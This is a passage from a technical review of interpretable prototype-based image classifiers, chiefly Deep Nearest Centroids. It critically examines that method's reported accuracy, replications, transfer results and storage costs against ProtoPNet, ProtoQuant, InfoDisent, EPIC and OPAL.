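The standard model could also explain a sub-centroid by showing the whole cluster and reporting the test image's average similarity to its members. If m is the exact mean of the cluster, this average equals the dot product of the test image with m. Deep Nearest Centroids stores running averages, so the two would match only approximately. Each sub-centroid would also require showing about 320 photographs, and few users would look through them. Anchoring makes an exact explanation fit in one picture, but it slightly reduces accuracy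 and lets the peculiarities of that picture affect the model's decisions.

### What remains hidden

A user of the anchored model can see which stored image matched best and by how much, and could also look at every image the model compares against. At five seconds each, viewing all 4,000 photographs would take about five and a half hours, while viewing the 1.28 million used by a nearest-neighbour classifier would take 74 days without a break. This review could reveal mislabelled photographs or classes whose four images all look alike.

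Wang and colleagues say that the sub-centroid images vary in appearance, viewpoint, lighting and scale. They show 48 of the 4,000 images, covering four classes in the main text and eight randomly chosen classes in the appendix, but do not measure how varied the rest are. In *Knowledge-Driven Perception*, the first author, Wang (2023), labels the four main-text classes as goose, desktop computer, castle and convertible.

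Users cannot see why the backbone gives two photographs similar features. Wang and colleagues concede that users do not know how the model turns an image into features, but argue that users can still understand the decision and "verify" the similarities behind it. A user can verify the arithmetic by running the model again. By looking at the two pictures, the user learns only whether a person would also find them similar. Even if the pictures look similar to the user, the model may have matched them on different properties. If they don't look similar, the display doesn't show what the model responded to.

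Comparing whole images makes this harder because the model produces one number for the entire photograph, which doesn't show whether the match lies in the head or the background. ProtoPNet at least marks a region. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by clustering features of object parts, so its explanations point to parts of the object.

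Wang and colleagues write that users can "clearly understand" the model's decisions from these displays and that this helps establish trust, but they report no user study.

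## How accurate Deep Nearest Centroids is, and how its features transfer

Wang and colleagues compared Deep Nearest Centroids with softmax classifiers on ImageNet, using six backbones. For each backbone, they trained both versions from random weights with the default training settings of MMClassification, a public code library. For four of the backbones, they trained each version three times with different random seeds.

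| Backbone | Softmax, top-1 accuracy | Deep Nearest Centroids | Gain in points | Gain divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.20% ± 0.10 | 76.49% ± 0.09 | 0.29 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.52% ± 0.11 | 77.80% ± 0.10 | 0.28 | 3.3 |
| Swin-S | 83.02% ± 0.14 | 83.26% ± 0.13 | 0.24 | 2.2 |
| Swin-B | 83.36% ± 0.12 | 83.68% ± 0.12 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.76% | 72.04% | 0.28 | – |
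| Swin-T | 81.08% | 81.38% | 0.30 | – |

The ± figures are standard deviations between runs. The standard error in the last column is how much two three-run averages would typically differ by chance. With so few runs, a ratio of gain to standard error above about 2.8 would occur less than 5% of the time if the two classifiers were equally good. Three of the four gains exceed this threshold. The gain on Swin-S does not, but all six gains are in the same direction and about the same size, so the advantage in these experiments is probably real. It is also small, at 120 to 160 more correct answers on 50,000 validation images.

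Some of the gain may come from tuning, which differences between random seeds do not capture. Wang and colleagues compared several settings of their method on the same validation images that they used for the final results, while the softmax networks kept their default settings. Changing one clustering parameter alone moved ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.15 points. Deep Nearest Centroids raises top-5 accuracy by 0.79 points on ResNet-101 but by only 0.07 on ResNet-50. The larger gain may partly reflect an unusually weak baseline, because the softmax ResNet-101 has almost the same top-5 accuracy as the softmax ResNet-50 (93.06% and 93.01%), even though its top-1 accuracy is 1.3 points higher.

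ImageNetV2 provides newer test photographs of the same 1,000 classes, in three sets of 10,000. With ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues report gains over softmax of 0.66, 0.89 and 0.52 points, larger than on the original validation set. But they give no error bars, and the three sets are not independent tests because they draw on the same pool of candidate photographs. The softmax figures were also probably copied from an earlier publication, so they may come from a different training recipe. All six of them, top-1 and top-5, are round tenths of a percent, such as 63.30% and 92.00%, while the figures for Deep Nearest Centroids are not. With 10,000 images per set, accuracy can fall on any hundredth of a percent, so the chance of six round figures is about one in a million.

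### The CIFAR results and an independent rerun

Goto and colleagues retrained both classifiers on the smaller CIFAR datasets and got the opposite result. The table shows top-1 accuracy with four sub-centroids per class.

| Dataset and backbone | Softmax (Wang) | Deep Nearest Centroids (Wang) | Softmax (Goto) | Deep Nearest Centroids (Goto) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 95.55% | 95.78% | 95.52% | 95.17% |
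| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 95.58% | 95.82% | 95.46% | 95.34% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 79.81% | 79.91% | 80.07% | 78.88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 79.83% | 79.99% | 80.31% | 79.71% |

The gains in the original paper are weak evidence. On CIFAR-10, they are about 2.2 times their standard error. On CIFAR-100, they are 10 and 16 images out of 10,000, with no error bars. The losses in the rerun are clearer. Three of the four are more than four times their standard error, while the fourth, 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-101, could easily be chance. Goto and colleagues also tried ten sub-centroids per class, but every result was still below softmax. Top-5 accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50 fell from 94.99% to 92.92%.

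The two teams' softmax results are fairly close, so most of the disagreement is about the accuracy of Deep Nearest Centroids itself. One possible cause is the scale factor missing from the original paper, since Goto and colleagues found that their own classifier was sensitive to it. They also had less reason to tune Deep Nearest Centroids, because it competes with their own method. Either way, the advantage over softmax on these datasets depends on details that the original paper does not settle. Wang and colleagues' largest gain on CIFAR-10, from 93.55% to 94.49% with the smaller ResNet-18, has no error bars, and Goto and colleagues did not rerun that experiment.

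### Against other distance-based classifiers

Wang and colleagues report a much larger advantage over DeepNCM, the earlier network with one centroid per class. With ResNet-50, Deep Nearest Centroids is 2.11 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 (95.78% against 93.67%) and 7.16 points on CIFAR-100 (79.91% against 72.75%). The extra sub-centroids are unlikely to explain most of this gap, because reducing their number from four to one lowered ImageNet accuracy by only half a point. The rest probably comes from differences in how the two methods train the network and estimate its centroids.

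Deep Nearest Centroids is effectively tied in accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier. In 2018, Zhirong Wu, Alexei Efros and Stella Yu trained a ResNet-50 for 130 epochs to produce features suited to classifying an image by a vote among its nearest ImageNet training images. Wang and colleagues trained Deep Nearest Centroids for the same number of epochs and got 76.64%, against 76.57% for the earlier network. Goto and colleagues give the earlier result as 76.67%, which would reverse the order. Deep Nearest Centroids needs only 4,000 stored vectors, while the nearest-neighbour classifier needs one for every training image. The smaller storage requirement is a stronger argument for sub-centroids than the small accuracy gains over softmax.

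### What transfers to a new task

When researchers adapt an ImageNet network to a new task, they usually keep the backbone and discard the softmax layer, because each of its 1,000 weight vectors represents an ImageNet class. In a network with 2,048 features, this discards about two million learned weights. Deep Nearest Centroids has no such layer, so adapting it only requires computing new sub-centroids and continuing to train the backbone. Wang and colleagues therefore write that all the knowledge learned on the first task can be "completely transferred".

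All the learned weights in Deep Nearest Centroids transfer to a new task, but the user still has to replace the ImageNet sub-centroids. A softmax backbone also transfers in full, so any transfer advantage depends on whether training without a learned final layer produces a better backbone.

Wang and colleagues tested this on semantic segmentation, using ADE20K and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. For each of three segmentation models, they paired each kind of pretrained backbone with each kind of pixel classifier, to separate the effect of the backbone from that of the classifier. FCN and DeepLabV3 used ResNet-101, and UperNet used Swin-B.

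| Model and dataset | Softmax for both | Deep Nearest Centroids backbone only | Deep Nearest Centroids classifier only | Deep Nearest Centroids for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, ADE20K | 39.9% | 40.4% | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| DeepLabV3, ADE20K | 44.1% | 44.6% | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| UperNet, ADE20K | 48.0% | 48.4% | 48.6% | 50.5% |
| FCN, Cityscapes | 75.6% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 78.1% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
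| UperNet, Cityscapes | 79.8% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 80.9% |

Changing only the backbone adds 0.3 to 0.7 points, and changing only the classifier adds 0.6 to 1.2. The standard deviations over three runs are again about 0.1, so even the smallest gain is about three times its standard error. The backbone gains are the direct evidence that the features transfer better, because the models with the old and new backbones both classify pixels with an ordinary softmax layer. Changing the classifier adds nearly twice as much on average. Part of that gain may come from using ten sub-centroids per class, since DeepLabV3 did 1.1 points worse on ADE20K with one.

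The largest gain, 2.5 points for UperNet on ADE20K, is not typical. The backbone alone adds 0.4 points there and the classifier alone adds 0.6, so the other 1.5 points appear only when the two are combined. This extra gain is 0.7 points for FCN on ADE20K and 0.2 or less in the other four rows. Wang and colleagues report 62.6 million learned parameters for DeepLabV3 with both changes. The ResNet-101 backbone accounts for 42.5 million of these, and the other 20 million belong to layers that the ImageNet model does not have. These counts contradict their suggestion that the combination helps because the model then learns no new parameters for the new task.

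Gains were smaller on a third segmentation dataset, COCO-Stuff. Using Deep Nearest Centroids for both parts added 0.86 points for FCN, 0.78 for DeepLabV3 and 0.52 for UperNet, all reported without error bars. On this dataset, UperNet gained almost nothing extra from the combination.

Wang and colleagues also compared their DeepLabV3 result on Cityscapes with ContrastiveSeg, a method that keeps the softmax classifier but adds a loss to pull pixels of the same class together. ContrastiveSeg scored 79.1%, against 79.8% for Deep Nearest Centroids. But Deep Nearest Centroids also scored 79.1% when it started from the softmax backbone, so its lead seems to come from pretraining rather than from how it classifies pixels.

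When ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 models were fine-tuned to classify the CUB-200-2011 birds, accuracy was 85.21% with Deep Nearest Centroids and 84.48% with softmax, a difference of about 42 test photographs. Neither figure has an error bar. Goto and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.25 points for their own method on this dataset. If the accuracy of these two models varies as much, a gap of 0.73 points between single runs would be suggestive at most.

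### Finding classes that the labels leave out

The two classifiers differ most in the test with coarse labels, where a network trains on broad categories and is then tested on whether its features match each test image to a training image of the same fine class. Wang and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes they grouped into 127 broad ones using WordNet, a database of word meanings.

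| Labels in training and testing | Backbone | Softmax | Deep Nearest Centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 then 100 classes | ResNet-50 | 53.22% | 67.46% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 then 100 classes | ResNet-101 | 54.31% | 68.13% |
| ImageNet, 127 then 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 | 43.23% | 52.21% |
| ImageNet, 127 then 1,000 classes | ResNet-101 | 45.31% | 54.60% |

The classifiers differ by at most 0.12 points on the broad categories themselves. Goto and colleagues, who were not on the original team, also reproduced the CIFAR result, with a similar gap for ResNet-50 and a wider one for ResNet-101 (48.96% against 67.48%). In their plots of the features, Deep Nearest Centroids separated leopards, foxes and skunks from other animals in the same broad category, but lions and tigers still overlapped.

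The experiment supports the claim that the backbone keeps more of the information needed to tell fine classes apart. This is narrower than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their model automatically discovers meaningful patterns within classes. The experiment doesn't test the sub-centroids, because the lookup uses individual training images. The sub-centroids also couldn't match the fine classes one to one, because there are usually four per category, while each CIFAR category contains five fine classes and each ImageNet category contains eight on average.

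Other methods get the same benefit without clustering. The 2018 nearest-neighbour network, which has no sub-centroids, reached 62.32% on CIFAR-100 and 52.75% on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Its ImageNet result was slightly above that of Deep Nearest Centroids. Goto and colleagues' classifier, which learns its directions by gradient descent, reached 70.94% on CIFAR-100 and 56.08% on ImageNet. The number of directions made little difference on CIFAR-100, where four gave 70.12% and thirteen gave 71.13%.

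Neither team reports an obvious control, which is to train Deep Nearest Centroids with a single centroid per broad category. If this version did nearly as well as the one with sub-centroids, the gain would come from some other part of the training, such as the use of cosine similarity. If it did only as well as softmax, the case for sub-centroids would be much stronger.

### Fewer learned parameters, more stored numbers

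With ResNet-50, the stored sub-centroids take up about four times as much space as the softmax weights they replace. The difference matters more for small networks. Wang and colleagues report that their method greatly reduces the parameter count of MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, from 3.50 million to 2.22 million. That count excludes the 4,000 sub-centroids, which contain 1,280 numbers each and add 5.12 million. A phone would have to store 7.34 million numbers in all, more than twice as many as with softmax.

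Gradient descent has fewer parameters to adjust, and the training images determine the sub-centroids once the backbone and cluster assignments are fixed. This may make the model easier to understand, but not smaller. Storing one centroid per class would take about as much space as a softmax layer, and each additional sub-centroid per class adds that amount again.

### Extensions to 3D shapes and motion

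Most of the work that builds on Deep Nearest Centroids changes the method or applies it to other data, so it provides little direct evidence about the original results. The most similar model is *Interpretable3D* (Feng, Quan and colleagues, 2024), which classifies point clouds, sets of points that represent the surface of a 3D object. The paper shares one author, Wenguan Wang, with the original. The model estimates 15 prototypes per class by clustering and averaging, then adjusts them with a form of learning vector quantization. In the last 20 epochs, it ties them to real training objects.

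On ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned objects with noise and missing parts, the full method is about as accurate as softmax. It scores 85.6% with the PointMLP backbone, compared with 85.4% for softmax, and 88.0% with PointNeXt, compared with 87.7%. With prototypes from Sinkhorn clustering alone, the procedure that Deep Nearest Centroids uses, accuracy was 80.3% and 84.2%, or 5.1 and 3.5 points below softmax. Adding the adjustment step raised these figures to as much as 84.1% and 86.4%, and Feng and colleagues closed the remaining gap by also changing the clustering algorithm.

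The weakness may be specific to difficult data. On ModelNet40, which has cleaner, computer-made shapes, PointNeXt reached 94.21% with clustered prototypes and no adjustment, compared with 94.0% with softmax. Still, the ScanObjectNN result shows that replacing a softmax layer with cluster averages can lower accuracy.

*Proto-FG3D* (Ma, Cong and colleagues, 2025), from an outside group, uses a method similar to Deep Nearest Centroids to distinguish subtypes of aeroplanes, cars and chairs from 12 rendered views of each object. Some subtypes are very rare in the training data, which has 14 tricycles and 2,027 sedans. The model keeps 20 prototypes per class and gives each view the class of its nearest prototype. It was more accurate than the softmax baselines, but its training adds a loss that pushes each view away from the wrong prototypes. Deep Nearest Centroids has no such loss, so the result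 doesn't show how accurate it would be on this task.

Two other models use clustering to form features, but not to make the final decision. *ProtoFormer*, from *Prototypical Transformer as Unified Motion Learners* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2024), groups image features around prototypes inside the network, then uses a decoder to estimate motion and depth. *Neural Clustering based Visual Representation Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues) presents a model with clustering built into the backbone and an ordinary learned layer for classification. It reaches 72.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 5.5 million parameters.

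No one appears to have independently replicated the ImageNet accuracy of Deep Nearest Centroids. Goto and colleagues copied the figure from the original paper, as they did for the bird images and Cityscapes.

### Newer baselines and unfamiliar images

Later classifiers have matched or exceeded the ImageNet gains of Deep Nearest Centroids. Goto and colleagues' method reached 77.19% accuracy with ResNet-50, 0.70 points higher than Deep Nearest Centroids, but it was slightly less accurate with Swin-S and Swin-B. Zhang and Gong's 2024 classifier improved Swin-B from 83.3% to 83.6%, practically the same gain as Deep Nearest Centroids, while keeping only one centre per class after training.

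The training recipe can matter far more than the classifier. Zhang and Gong report 79.3% for a softmax Swin-T with a plain recipe and 81.3% with the full set of image alterations and other training aids. Better backbones also make a larger difference than the classifier. In their tests, SGFormer-B, a 2023 transformer smaller than Swin-B, reached 84.7% with an ordinary linear classifier, a point above Swin-B with Deep Nearest Centroids.

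By 2025, many image systems used backbones pretrained on far more than ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Wang and colleagues trained all their ImageNet models from scratch, so their results don't show whether a gain of 0.3 points would hold with such a backbone. Strong pretrained features might already separate the groups within a class. The training would then have less to improve, but the clusters could be more meaningful.

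Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their model "struggles in handling out-of-distribution data", meaning images unlike those it was trained on. They describe this as a limitation of all discriminative classifiers, and leave tests of robustness to such images, to noise and to deliberate attacks for future work. The model gives every image the label of its nearest sub-centroid, even if the image shows something outside the 1,000 classes.

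A distance-based model could in principle reject an image that is far from every sub-centroid. This would work only if the backbone mapped unfamiliar objects far from the sub-centroids, which the training loss doesn't require. The backbone learns only to place images of known classes near their own sub-centroids and away from other classes, so it may still map an unfamiliar object close to a sub-centroid. Wang and colleagues do not test a rejection threshold, and their ImageNetV2 results don't show whether one would work, because the new photographs show the same 1,000 classes.

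## What prototypes cost in accuracy

On ImageNet, Deep Nearest Centroids was slightly more accurate than the softmax layer it replaced. Many researchers expect interpretable models to be less accurate. Schlinge and colleagues write that nobody has yet made truly interpretable models as accurate as black-box ones, and that non-interpretable models usually do better on image tasks. Rudin, who co-wrote the ProtoPNet paper, thinks this trade-off is not inevitable.

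Requiring a network to use prototypes rules out some of the functions it could otherwise learn, so its best possible fit to the training images can only stay the same or get worse. Accuracy on new images can still rise if the excluded functions mostly fitted chance patterns in the training set. Settling whether prototypes reduce accuracy therefore requires an experiment that compares a prototype model with one that has the same backbone and training but an ordinary last layer.

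### ProtoPNet against its own backbones

Chen and colleagues made this comparison for six backbones, training each version three times on the same cropped bird photographs.

| Backbone | Ordinary last layer | ProtoPNet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
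| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |

The standard deviations are 0.1 to 0.4 points, so only the DenseNet-121 difference could easily be due to chance. ProtoPNet raised accuracy with the two weakest backbones and lowered it with the others. The average loss is 0.8 points, but someone who wanted only the most accurate model would lose 2.1 points by choosing prototypes, which is the gap between the best ProtoPNet and the best ordinary network.

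Chen and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones, which together reached 84.8%. The combined model keeps the same form of explanation but has 6,000 prototypes, ten per species in each network. Combining three ordinary networks usually raises accuracy too, but the paper doesn't report a result for such a combination.

### Part prototypes from clustered patches

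Zhu and colleagues build part prototypes with the kind of clustering that Deep Nearest Centroids applies to whole images. Their main backbone is DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on 142 million unlabeled images. DINOv2 splits an image into small patches and produces a feature vector for each patch.

The first training stage leaves the backbone unchanged. The model discards background patches, then divides the remaining patches of each species among three or five prototypes by equal-size Sinkhorn clustering. Each prototype is a running average of its patches. This stage takes one pass through the training images and uses only the species labels.

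To classify a bird, the model finds the patch most similar to each prototype and computes a weighted average of these similarities for each species. Each prototype affects only its own species' score, whereas in ProtoPNet a prototype can also lower other species' scores.

In the second stage, the prototypes stay fixed and the features adapt to them. Zhu and colleagues insert one new block into the transformer, which initially passes its input on unchanged. They then train only this block and the prototype weights for five epochs. Training lowers both the classification error and a second loss that pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype and away from the other prototypes of the same species. Deep Nearest Centroids instead recomputes its sub-centroids as the backbone changes.

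Zhu and colleagues judge the prototypes by three main scores:

- Consistency measures how reliably a prototype matches the same body part in different photographs.
- Stability measures whether it still matches that part after someone adds noise to the photograph.
- Distinctiveness measures whether the prototypes of a species match different places. It draws a box of fixed size around each best match, averages the overlap over all pairs of boxes and subtracts the result from 1. Five prototypes form ten pairs, so if two boxes coincide and no others touch, the score is 90%.

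Prototypes scattered over the background would also get a high distinctiveness score, so Zhu and colleagues add a fourth score, comprehensiveness. It compares the area that all the prototypes highlight with the outline of the bird.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering without its constraints | 4.1% | 75.5% | 49.5% | 9.25% |
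| Background patches kept | 28.4% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 64.29% |
| First stage only | 63.7% | 83.4% | 96.1% | 77.96% |
| Second stage without the added loss | 55.6% | 77.7% | 80.4% | 90.78% |
| Full method | 66.4% | 83.0% | 96.7% | 91.02% |

The constraints in the top row are the equal-size rule and the rule that each patch belongs to one cluster. Without them, the prototypes were nearly useless for classification. The test drops both rules at once, so it doesn't show how much the equal-size rule contributes by itself.

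With the backbone frozen, the model is 13 points less accurate than the full method. The use of prototypes doesn't account for the whole gap. The first stage also doesn't train the model to tell species apart, since each prototype is an average over one species, computed without regard to what similar species look like. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the same frozen features would show how much of the gap comes from the prototypes, but the paper doesn't include one.

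Fine-tuning without the added loss raised accuracy to 90.78%, but the prototypes then moved between body parts more often and overlapped more. With the loss, they became consistent and distinct again, and accuracy rose by another 0.24 points, or about 14 of the 5,794 test photographs, which may be chance. The result is still evidence against a strict trade-off, because the loss made the prototypes much more consistent without measurably reducing accuracy.

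The paper doesn't report the accuracy of DINOv2 with an ordinary last layer, so how much accuracy the method loses overall is unknown. It does make a comparable test of a different kind of model, which first predicts named attributes of a bird and then uses them to choose the species. Built directly on the backbone, this model reached 90.06% accuracy but only 15.6% on a score for whether its attribute predictions can be trusted. Adding Zhu and colleagues' prototypes raised the trust score to 47.0% and lowered accuracy by about two points, to 88.18%.

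Accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. Zhu and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet on DINOv2 with five prototypes per species. It reached 88.16% accuracy, less than three points below their own model, but its consistency was 1.3% and its distinctiveness 12.0%. The choice of backbone affected accuracy more than the choice of prototype model. When they replaced DINOv2 with its predecessor DINO, trained only on ImageNet, ProtoPNet lost 9.3 points and their own model lost 3.9.

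### A shared codebook on a frozen backbone

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, February 2026) starts from a trained classifier, freezes its backbone and replaces only the last layer. It describes every image with a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that all classes share. The rule of thumb is ten vectors, or codes, per class, which would be 10,000 for ImageNet.

The first stage learns the codebook without labels. It assigns the feature vector z of each image region to the code c with the highest cosine similarity, then adjusts the codes to lower the average of

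‖z − c‖²

over all regions. For a fixed group of regions, the vector that minimises this sum is their mean. Each code therefore moves towards the average of a cluster, much like a sub-centroid, except that the cluster contains regions instead of whole images and can mix classes.

The second stage learns how to classify images from the codes. At each position in the image, the model turns the similarities to all codes into shares that add up to 1:

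p(m) = exp(α cos(z, c(m))) / Σ exp(α cos(z, c(j)))

where the sum runs over all codes j, and a large α gives nearly the whole share to the closest code. The presence score of a code is its highest share at any position. The score of a class is a weighted sum of the presence scores, with no negative weights. For example, if a code for white petals has a presence of 0.9 and a weight of 2 for "daisy", it adds 1.8 to the score for "daisy".

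On ImageNet, ProtoQuant was less accurate than the ordinary classifier with all three backbones.

| Backbone | Ordinary last layer | ProtoQuant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% | −2.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% | −1.27 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70% | 80.13% | −0.57 |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a mid-sized vision transformer. The smallest loss depends partly on the baseline, a transformer that Janusz and colleagues adapted to average its patch features, as their own method requires. The standard version classifies from a separate summary vector and reaches 81.07% accuracy, 0.94 percentage points above ProtoQuant.

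The losses were smaller on datasets whose classes look alike. Each cell gives the ordinary classifier's accuracy, then ProtoQuant's. DeiT-Small is a small vision transformer.

| Backbone | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.5%, 82.5% | 89.0%, 88.2% | 89.0%, 88.0% | 92.8%, 95.4% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4%, 87.6% | 92.4%, 92.6% | 92.0%, 91.2% | 97.1%, 97.0% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.9%, 86.9% | 89.9%, 91.0% | 89.8%, 89.8% | 96.4%, 95.0% |

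Accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point on average across these twelve comparisons. The loss is larger when explanations are kept short. On the birds with ConvNeXt-Tiny, accuracy was 87.76% when each class could use the whole codebook, but 67.21% when each class kept only its ten codes with the largest weights. Fine-tuning after this pruning raised accuracy to 86.07%, which is 2.3 points below the ordinary network, compared with less than one point below when the whole codebook is available.

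Enlarging the codebook did little to improve accuracy on the birds, which was 87.67% with 4,000 codes and 87.44% with 128,000. Janusz and colleagues suggest that the extra codes begin to represent peculiarities of single images.

### Turning existing features into prototypes

*InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) also freezes the backbone but stores no prototype vectors. It treats each channel, which is one position in the feature vector, as a prototype. A channel has a value at every location in the image. An ordinary network averages these values, while InfoDisent adds the highest positive value and the lowest negative one. If a channel has the values 3, 1, 0 and −2 at four locations, the average is 0.5 and InfoDisent's result is 3 − 2 = 1. Only two locations affect the result, so a user can see where it came from.

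Before this step, the model rotates the feature space, which preserves all distances and angles. The rotation determines which directions serve as channels, and training adjusts it toward directions whose peak values help to identify the class. If the model used ordinary averages instead of peak values, the rotation would make no difference, because the last layer could undo it. For a photograph of an agaric mushroom, Struski and colleagues interpret the five most important channels as the hat, the white leg, a reddish shine, a strawberry-like texture and the mossy ground in the background.

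On ImageNet, InfoDisent lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 79.2% and that of Swin-S from 83.4% to 81.4%. MaxViT, another transformer, lost 0.1 points, from 83.4% to 83.3%. Struski and colleagues say that their method matches the performance of ordinary models, which is true of MaxViT but overstates the results for the other two. On cropped images of birds and cars, four convolutional backbones showed changes ranging from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.1.

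Janusz and colleagues report an accuracy of 67.80% for InfoDisent on ImageNet with ResNet-50, 13 points below their ordinary baseline. This gap probably overstates the loss. Their InfoDisent figure for ViT-B/16 is identical to the one in the original paper, so they may have copied the ResNet-50 figure too, and the original paper may have used weaker ResNet-50 weights than the baseline did. Published versions of ResNet-50 differ in accuracy by several points, and the softmax version of Wang and colleagues reached only 76.20%.

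EPIC, a 2025 method that shares authors with InfoDisent, avoids any loss of accuracy. As Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *OPAL*, EPIC applies a learned, invertible transformation to the channels of a trained classifier and leaves the predictions unchanged. If the transformation is a matrix U, one can see why this is possible. A class score w·x stays the same when Ux replaces x and the inverse of U adjusts the weights to compensate:

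w·x = (w U⁻¹)·(U x)

The new channels divide the same score into different parts. The explanation is post hoc, but its contributions add up exactly to the model's own score, so Rudin's objection to separate explanations doesn't apply. The user still has to judge whether the new channels correspond to anything recognisable. Carretero and colleagues object that such methods cannot improve the features they explain, so the quality of the prototypes depends on what the model had already learned.

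### Prototypes fixed before training

Carretero and colleagues' model OPAL, from August 2026, fixes its prototypes before training the whole backbone to fit them. Each class has five prototypes, and each prototype is one axis of the output space, so 200 bird species need 1,000 axes. A learned layer gives every location in the image one value per axis. A softmax makes the values at each location add up to 1, so a location can strongly support only one prototype.

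The model then keeps the highest value s(k) of each prototype over all locations. It compares the list of these values with a fixed direction for each class, which gives equal weight to the class's five axes and none to the rest. The cosine similarity with class c is

Σ s(k) / (√5 ‖s‖)

where the sum runs over the five prototypes of class c. The denominator is the same for every class, so the class whose five peaks have the largest sum wins. A user can check this decision with simple addition.

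OPAL uses the word "prototype" loosely, however. Its prototypes are axes rather than stored examples, and the model does not compare the test image with any other image. The patches shown beside the test image in the paper's displays come from other images of the predicted class. They illustrate what each axis usually responds to but play no part in the decision.

With ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL beat the ordinary network on all five fine-grained datasets, by 1.6 points on average. Across nine convolutional backbones and five datasets, it matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.9 points. The baselines are weak, which may be why these results seem to reverse the expected trade-off. The largest gain was on cars with ResNet-50, where accuracy rose from 71.9% to 84.3%. Janusz and colleagues got 89.0% from an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same dataset, and Struski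 and colleagues got 93.1% with cropped photographs.

Carretero and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for every model, which may have suited some backbones badly. The accuracy of their ordinary ConvNeXt networks on cars fell as the networks got larger, from 87.8% for the smallest of three to 82.1% for the largest. Where OPAL beats the ordinary networks, the reason may only be that it trains better with these settings. On birds with ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL's 85.6% is above their baseline of 84.2% but below the 88.4% that Janusz and colleagues got from an ordinary version of the same network.

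On ImageNet, OPAL reached 76.1% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, against 76.7% for the ordinary network. This baseline is also low, since the same architecture reached 82.1% in the 2022 paper that introduced it. The 0.6-point loss therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a well-trained network would lose by using OPAL.

### Why Deep Nearest Centroids seems to avoid the cost

The part-based models lost accuracy in nearly all of these ImageNet tests, while Deep Nearest Centroids gained about 0.3 points. One reason is that it is much less constrained, since it changes only the last step and its boundaries can be more flexible than those of a softmax layer. Its backbone also trains freely from the start, so it can learn features that suit cluster means. The 13-point gap in Zhu and colleagues' test suggests how much this adaptation can matter. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet results don't show how sub-centroids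 would affect accuracy on a frozen backbone.

Another reason is that Deep Nearest Centroids doesn't have to find parts. It compares one feature vector for the whole image, so no single region has to supply recognisable evidence. Carretero and colleagues' tests show that requiring such evidence can lower accuracy. When they made an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny use the peak of each channel instead of the average, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 79.6% on birds and from 87.8% to 75.7% on cars. When the channels also had to compete for each location, it fell to 54.6% on birds and 31.9% on cars.

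Requiring localised evidence does not always reduce accuracy much, though. When OPAL already had its learned layer and fixed axes, switching from averages to competing peaks changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.1 points on the five datasets. The rest of OPAL had been designed around localised evidence, and its whole backbone could adapt to it. ProtoQuant and InfoDisent require localised evidence from a backbone trained to supply averages, which may explain some of their lost accuracy on ImageNet.

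Deep Nearest Centroids sometimes loses accuracy too. Goto and colleagues found it less accurate than softmax on the CIFAR datasets, and Feng and colleagues found that accuracy on scanned 3D objects fell by several points when they used clustered prototypes alone. Even where it matches softmax, its explanations don't mark regions of the image, as a part-based model's do.

### What else a user gives up

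The models also differ in what they store and what they can show. The accuracy column compares each model with an ordinary classifier on the same backbone, using the results from that model's paper.

| Model | Backbone | What a prototype is | What the user sees | Change on ImageNet, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Nearest Centroids | Trained | Mean of similar images, or one real image | Whole photographs | +0.2 to +0.3 |
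| ProtoQuant | Frozen | Learned vector that all classes share | Regions | −3.0 to −0.6 |
| InfoDisent | Frozen | Channel after a rotation | Regions | −2.0 to −0.1 |
| EPIC | Frozen | Channel after an invertible transformation | Prototype examples | 0 by design |
| OPAL | Trained | Fixed axis | Regions | −0.6 |

A model's total number of prototypes is a poor guide to the length of its explanations. In tests by Schlinge and colleagues, 99.3% of the weights in ProtoPNet's last layer for the birds were effectively zero, which leaves about 14 of the 2,000 prototypes for each species. But most of the 2,000 still respond to an average photograph, because the model compares all 200 species. A user can read why one species got its score but not why the other 199 scored lower.

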